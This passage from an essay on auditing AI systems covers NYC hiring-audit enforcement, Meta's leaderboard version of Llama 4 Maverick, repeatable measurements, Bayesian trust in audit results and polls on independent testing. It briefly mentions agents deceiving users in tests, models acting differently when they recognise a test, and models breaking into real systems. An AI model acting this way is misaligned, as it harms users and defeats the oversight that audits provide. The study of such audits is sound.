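The city was also poor at checking the audits that employers did publish. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that state auditors had reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these potential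 violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the publication of results.

If all 17 were real violations and the city's finding was one of them, the city found about 6% of the problems that the state found. This is the closest thing to a detection rate for AI audits under a law, but it is rough. The 17 are only potential violations, and the city has declined to investigate them all fully. The state auditors may also have missed others. The count doesn't show how many of the 32 companies had a problem. And because every company in the sample had published an audit, the comparison doesn't cover employers that should have published one but didn't.

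The city's methods help explain the gap. According to DLA Piper, its staff did not use their workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available. The department mostly waited for complaints, which rarely reached it. When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never got through to the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

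Timko and Schmidt report that the city, in its reply, cited limited resources and said it had seen no evidence of widespread violations. The second point is weak, because a department that receives few complaints and reviews audits superficially would see little evidence of violations even if they were widespread. The city accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

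The state auditors tested whether the city could recognise a defective audit, but not whether the audits were right about the tools. Checking that would require someone to obtain the hiring data and recalculate the selection rates, much as the colleges in Gujarat took new samples.

### The model that Meta entered on a leaderboard

In April 2025, outsiders caught, without a formal audit, a misleading comparison by Meta. The company had released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, and advertised a score of 1,417 on the voting site Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. However, a note in Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta released.

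People who tried the released model soon noticed that it wrote more plainly than the experimental version on the leaderboard, which gave long, chatty replies full of emojis. The site's operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests so that anyone could read the replies. They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised that version to appeal to voters, and they changed their rules. When they added the released model to the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd.

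Meta had disclosed the difference, but anyone who saw only the ranking would have formed a false impression of the model they could download. This was misrepresentation in the broader sense of an overstated claim, though not a simple falsehood.

Outsiders could expose the difference because they could read the experimental version's replies on the site and run the released model themselves. With a closed model, they would have had to rely on whatever version the developer chose to serve. The change was also easy to spot, since the emojis were noticeable without a statistical test. A version that was only a little more persuasive might have attracted no attention.

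Chou and colleagues recommend that developers commit to versioned public models, so that everyone knows which model a result belongs to. That would have prevented the confusion over Maverick, but it would not stop a developer from testing many versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested on the site before the release. If 27 equally good models each get a score with some random error, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. The released model's score could therefore be inflated even if it were exactly the model that Meta tested.

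### What can be measured again

The Gujarat trial worked because someone could return to the same chimney and take another sample. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch did not prove that an auditor had lied. But that variation would not make hundreds of readings by auditors consistently lower than the repeat readings.

Some claims about AI systems can be checked the same way. Suppose an auditor reports that an agent deceived users in 1% of 1,000 test runs, and a second team repeats the test and finds 3%. The difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The second team needs to use the same model, settings, tools and tasks, and the model must not behave differently because it recognises the test.

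Running a task again may not show what an agent did in the past. If an agent deleted a customer's files in March, it may do something else when given the same task in June. The developer may also have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI did with the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The table shows which kinds of claims auditors can check.

| Developer's claim | Can outsiders measure it again? | What they need |
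|---|---|---|
| The agent deceives users in 1% of test runs | Yes | The same model, settings, tools and tasks |
| The released model earned the published score | Yes | The released model and the original test |
| No agent attacked an outside system last year | No, but they can search the records | Complete logs that neither the agent nor the developer could alter |
| The developer did not pick the best of many versions | No | A plan that the developer registered in advance |

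The Gujarat detection rates therefore apply mainly to the first two kinds of claim. For the other two, auditors depend on what the developer preserved or committed to beforehand. If an AI developer kept no logs, a second auditor could not recheck its claims the way a second visit to a plant can recheck its chimney emissions.

Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while only a few organisations can audit a leading AI model in depth. An AI auditor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that longer assignments may be better where auditors have to spend time learning about each client, as in financial auditing. An outside body could assign an AI evaluator to a developer for several years, which would still prevent the developer from replacing an evaluator that criticised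 it.

A small market also weakens random checks. If someone repeats a fifth of all audits, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of being checked at least once, but an auditor who falsifies two has only a 36% chance. With so few audits of leading AI models each year, it would make more sense to repeat some of the tests in every audit and choose them only after the auditor has submitted the results.

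## How the choice of auditor affects trust

Most people who hear about an AI audit will never repeat its tests, so they have to judge the result by the few things they can see, including who the auditor is. They can therefore trust an audit more or less than it deserves. How much trust it deserves depends on how often the auditor passes safe systems and how often it passes unsafe ones.

### What a pass is worth

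Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change someone's mind. The odds that a system is safe after a pass are

odds before the audit × (share of safe systems passed / share of unsafe systems passed)

Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that the system is safe. An independent auditor passes 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so a pass multiplies the odds of safety by 4.5 and raises the probability to 82%. A developer reports a pass for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones, so its pass multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and raises the probability to only 54%. The table adds an independent auditor with so little access that it misses most faults. All the pass rates, here and in the table, are invented.

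| Who reports the result | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Developer | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Independent auditor with little access | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |

Independence adds little here without access, because a pass from a poorly informed outside auditor is hardly more informative than one from the developer. A fail reported by the developer also deserves much more attention than a pass, since a fail moves the estimate by 30 percentage points and a pass moves it by 4.

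In the Gujarat trial, third-party auditors missed about 65% of pollution violations under the old system and about 14% under the reformed one. If they passed every reading that was truly within the limit, a report of compliance would raise a 50% chance of compliance to about 60% under the old system and 88% under the reformed one. Someone who knew only that a third party had done the audit couldn't tell which figure to use.

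### What people tell pollsters

Brundage and colleagues say the public prefers independent evaluation to self-assessment. They cite a nationally representative Gallup survey of US adults, reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* in September 2025. Asked who should test the safety of AI systems before release, 72% said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. These shares total more than 100%, so many people evidently wanted more than one tester. Only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own rules, so people were more willing to let companies test their own systems than regulate themselves. The poll is good evidence that Americans want independent tests, but it doesn't show that they want developers to stop testing.

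Other polls show similar support. In 2023 the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned a survey in nine countries, and the share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. In June 2026, 89% of 1,690 US adults supported mandatory third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). The same share supported requiring companies to publish their own safety test results.

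Support may be this high partly because the questions mention no drawbacks. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a poll in which support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the US to cede control. Support for independent audits might also fall if the question mentioned a delay or a higher price. However, 80% of Gallup's respondents wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

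Poll results vary far more on trust than on testing. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025, and they trusted AI companies less than any other institution the survey listed. Fathom (2025), an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, surveyed 2,036 people a few months earlier and found more trust in technology companies than in the federal government. The table compares the four American polls.

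| Poll | What the question was about | Companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems for safety | 37% | 48% |
| Anthropic | Trust to decide how AI is developed and used | 15% | 20% |
| Fathom | Trust to provide effective and appropriate AI governance | 50% | 35% |
| Verasight | Who is more trusted to determine whether a model is safe | 14% (Anthropic only) | 30% |

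Trust in companies ranges from 14% to 50%, so a writer could support almost any conclusion by choosing one figure. Some of the difference may come from whether the survey used the term "AI companies" or "tech companies", since "tech companies" could remind people of firms they have used for years. In Anthropic's survey, 43% trusted independent experts, nearly three times the figure for AI companies. But that question was about making decisions, whereas an auditor only reports on decisions others have made.

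Verasight's trust question comes closest to auditing, though the choice was between the government and Anthropic, with no independent auditor. The question was about a particular model, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Republicans favoured the government by 38% to 9%, perhaps partly because their party held the White House. If so, a government auditor's credibility could change after an election even if its methods stayed the same.

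People may also have different bodies in mind when they ask for independent oversight. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2,000 US adults considered six options for managing powerful AI systems, including the US government, a private company and no oversight. They preferred partnerships between several countries or between government and business.

### Labels and certificates

Many customers will see an audit only as a label on a product. In *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, a British study by Thinks Strategy and Insight, most participants needed no further information to trust an AI product once they knew it had a certificate. They wanted the issuer to be independent and expert, but they generally relied on shortcuts such as a familiar brand and did not look closely at testing or governance. When a product seemed very risky, such as a self-driving car, many also wanted to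 see other people use it first.

A label can therefore produce a lot of trust regardless of the quality of the audit behind it. On the invented rates, a customer who trusted a developer's own label as much as an independent auditor's would be 82% confident in a system when only 54% confidence was justified. Undeserved trust might also weaken support for rules that the company needs. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found in a 2023 survey that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, though the survey doesn't show that trust causes the opposition.

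Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap". The public believes that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise less than that. An AI label could reduce the gap by showing the auditor's name, the date and the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true, and the label would then have to lapse too.

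People agree less about who should issue labels. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central body to issue them so that companies couldn't invent their own. Others thought access to the certification method would create transparency, because people could check whether a system worked as they expected. If the method is open, people could trust even a developer's own label, but only for claims where outsiders can repeat the measurements.

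Payment is another source of doubt. Industry professionals quoted in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) saw a conflict of interest in paying auditors for certification. Yet Brundage and colleagues say that companies willingly pay Underwriters Laboratories to test consumer products, because customers avoid products without trusted outside assurance. They blame the failures at Enron and Wirecard partly on auditors that depended on a few large clients for most of their revenue. A certifier with thousands of clients can withstand losing one, and would lose more if customers stopped trusting its certification. AI auditing has only a handful of leading developers as potential clients, so it looks closer to the Enron and Wirecard cases.

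Auditors may also disagree about what a label should certify. Interviews on AI ethics auditing in Schiff (2024) suggest that regulations and standards are considerably ambiguous and that there are few established best practices. Two honest auditors could therefore set quite different requirements for the same label.

A careful auditor's reputation may also suffer from another auditor's failure. After the 2008 milk scandal in China, distrust spread to other companies and lasted for years, according to Brundage and colleagues. A food safety scandal can't show how customers would react to a bad AI audit, but it suggests that careful auditors have a reason to want lenient ones out of the market.

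### How an experiment could separate the auditor from the audit

Polls and interviews record what people say they would trust. To measure the effect of the auditor's identity, researchers would run a survey experiment, giving randomly chosen groups the same audit report and changing only who ran or paid for the audit. Each participant would then estimate the chance that the system is safe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4% used survey experiments.

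The experiment should also vary the quality of the audit. If people trusted a superficial independent audit more than a thorough developer-run one, the auditor's identity would be affecting their trust more than the quality of the evidence. If the experiment asked participants whether they would use the system, yes or no, researchers would need nearly 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% answering yes.

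Haverals and Martin's experiment, in which authorship labels swayed readers' judgments, is the nearest comparison, although it concerned literary style. A customer who sees only a company's name and the word "passed" has no test log to check and may be as easy to sway as those readers.

### When rivals test each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems. Brundage and colleagues list this exchange among several promising but early developments. Each company was a third party to the systems it tested, but it also sold competing ones.

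Praise from a competitor can be more convincing than its criticism. A rival has the expertise to test a leading model and a commercial reason to find faults. Suppose this makes it strict, so that it passes only 60% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones (these rates are also invented). Starting from even odds, its pass would raise the probability that a system is safe to 86%, slightly more than the independent auditor's pass would. Its fail would lower the probability to 31%, compared with 11% for the independent auditor, because a strict rival also fails many safe systems.

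However, when two rival companies audit each other, each has a reason to be gentle because it knows the other is writing about it. They also share an interest in the industry's reputation, which a scandal at either company could damage. If these incentives made each as lenient as the developer in the first example, a rival's pass would be no more reliable than a self-report. The companies might also use similar methods and so overlook the same faults.

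As a safeguard, both companies could lodge their findings with a neutral body before either sees the other's. This would stop them from softening a report in response to a draft, but not from agreeing in advance to be lenient. A rival may also get less access than an independent auditor would, since a company has good reason not to show a competitor how it trains its models. The exchange doesn't show how strict either company was, because nobody had an independent list of the faults each should have found.

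### The case for developer-run audits

The developer can examine a system's training, internals and records without negotiating for access. It can also test early versions, repeat a test overnight and fix a fault before release.

Developers sometimes publish findings that hurt them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, and later withdrew an explanation that was more favourable to the models. It also published a survey showing how little Americans trust AI companies. Such findings are more believable because they go against the publishing company's interests.

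The advocates of outside audits have interests of their own. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, and its funders include Fathom and an AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer sees audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes. AVERI does not plan to sell audits itself. Fathom's own research, *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)*, reports that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of the verification bodies it promotes and 17% a negative one, but the way Fathom described its own idea could easily have affected that result.

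### The case against them

The main objection is that the developer selects what to test and what to publish. A damaging disclosure shows that a company sometimes releases bad news, but outsiders don't know how much it held back. Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, told Kahn that companies "kind of write their own rules" for outside testing.

Honest staff may also fail to report a problem. Brundage and colleagues point to research on groupthink, in which members of close teams keep doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. Some of the professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* had identified bias but felt unable to act, because they expected resistance or their leaders had dismissed such concerns before. Better access would not have helped them, since they had already found the bias.

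Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly to excessive self-certification, which let commercial pressure override safety concerns. An outside auditor that works with several developers can also compare their practices, whereas a developer sees mainly its own and may not realise that they have fallen behind.

An outside check can make a developer's audit more credible without repeating all of the work. In the first example, the developer reported a pass for 80% of unsafe systems. If an outside check caught half of those false passes and raised no false alarms, only 40% of unsafe systems would pass, and a pass would raise the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 70%. The check would have to catch about three quarters of the false passes to match the independent auditor's 82%. This only works if the developer cannot ignore the result. *Filling gaps in trustworthy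 development of AI* (2021) argues that audits add to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences.

### Whether admitting faults raises trust

A developer's admission that its system failed an audit should lower trust in the system and may raise trust in the developer. Suppose, again using invented shares, that half of all developers run audits as accurate as the independent auditor's and publish the true results, while the other half report a pass whatever they find.

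A developer that admits a failure must be one of the candid ones. The failure lowers the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 11%. If the same developer later reports a pass for a different system, the chance that the second system is safe rises from 50% to 82%. A pass reported by a developer with no record raises that chance to only 61%, because the developer might be one that never reports a failure.

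An unbroken record of passes, by contrast, lowers trust in a developer's reports. If a developer reports passes for three systems, each of which had an even chance of being safe, the chance that it is candid falls from 50% to 14%. A fourth pass would then raise the chance that the fourth system is safe from 50% to only 53%. The fall in trust would be much smaller if nearly all systems were safe, since even candid developers would seldom have a failure to report.

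This reasoning fails if developers use admissions strategically. A company could disclose a minor fault to gain credibility and then hide a major one. An admission is better evidence of candour when it damages the company and when nobody else was about to expose the fault.

People may not reason this way. None of the polls described here measured how an admission affects trust. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported publishing test results, which shows that Americans want to know about faults, but someone can want bad news and still think less of the company that delivers it. If most customers react like that, candid developers will lose business to secretive ones, and developers will have less reason to look for faults.

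Researchers could measure how the source of a disclosure affects trust by describing the same fault to every participant and varying whether the developer, an outside auditor or a journalist revealed it. They would need to ask separately about trust in the faulty system, the company and the company's next safety claim, because a developer's admission could reduce trust in the system while increasing trust in the company and its next claim.
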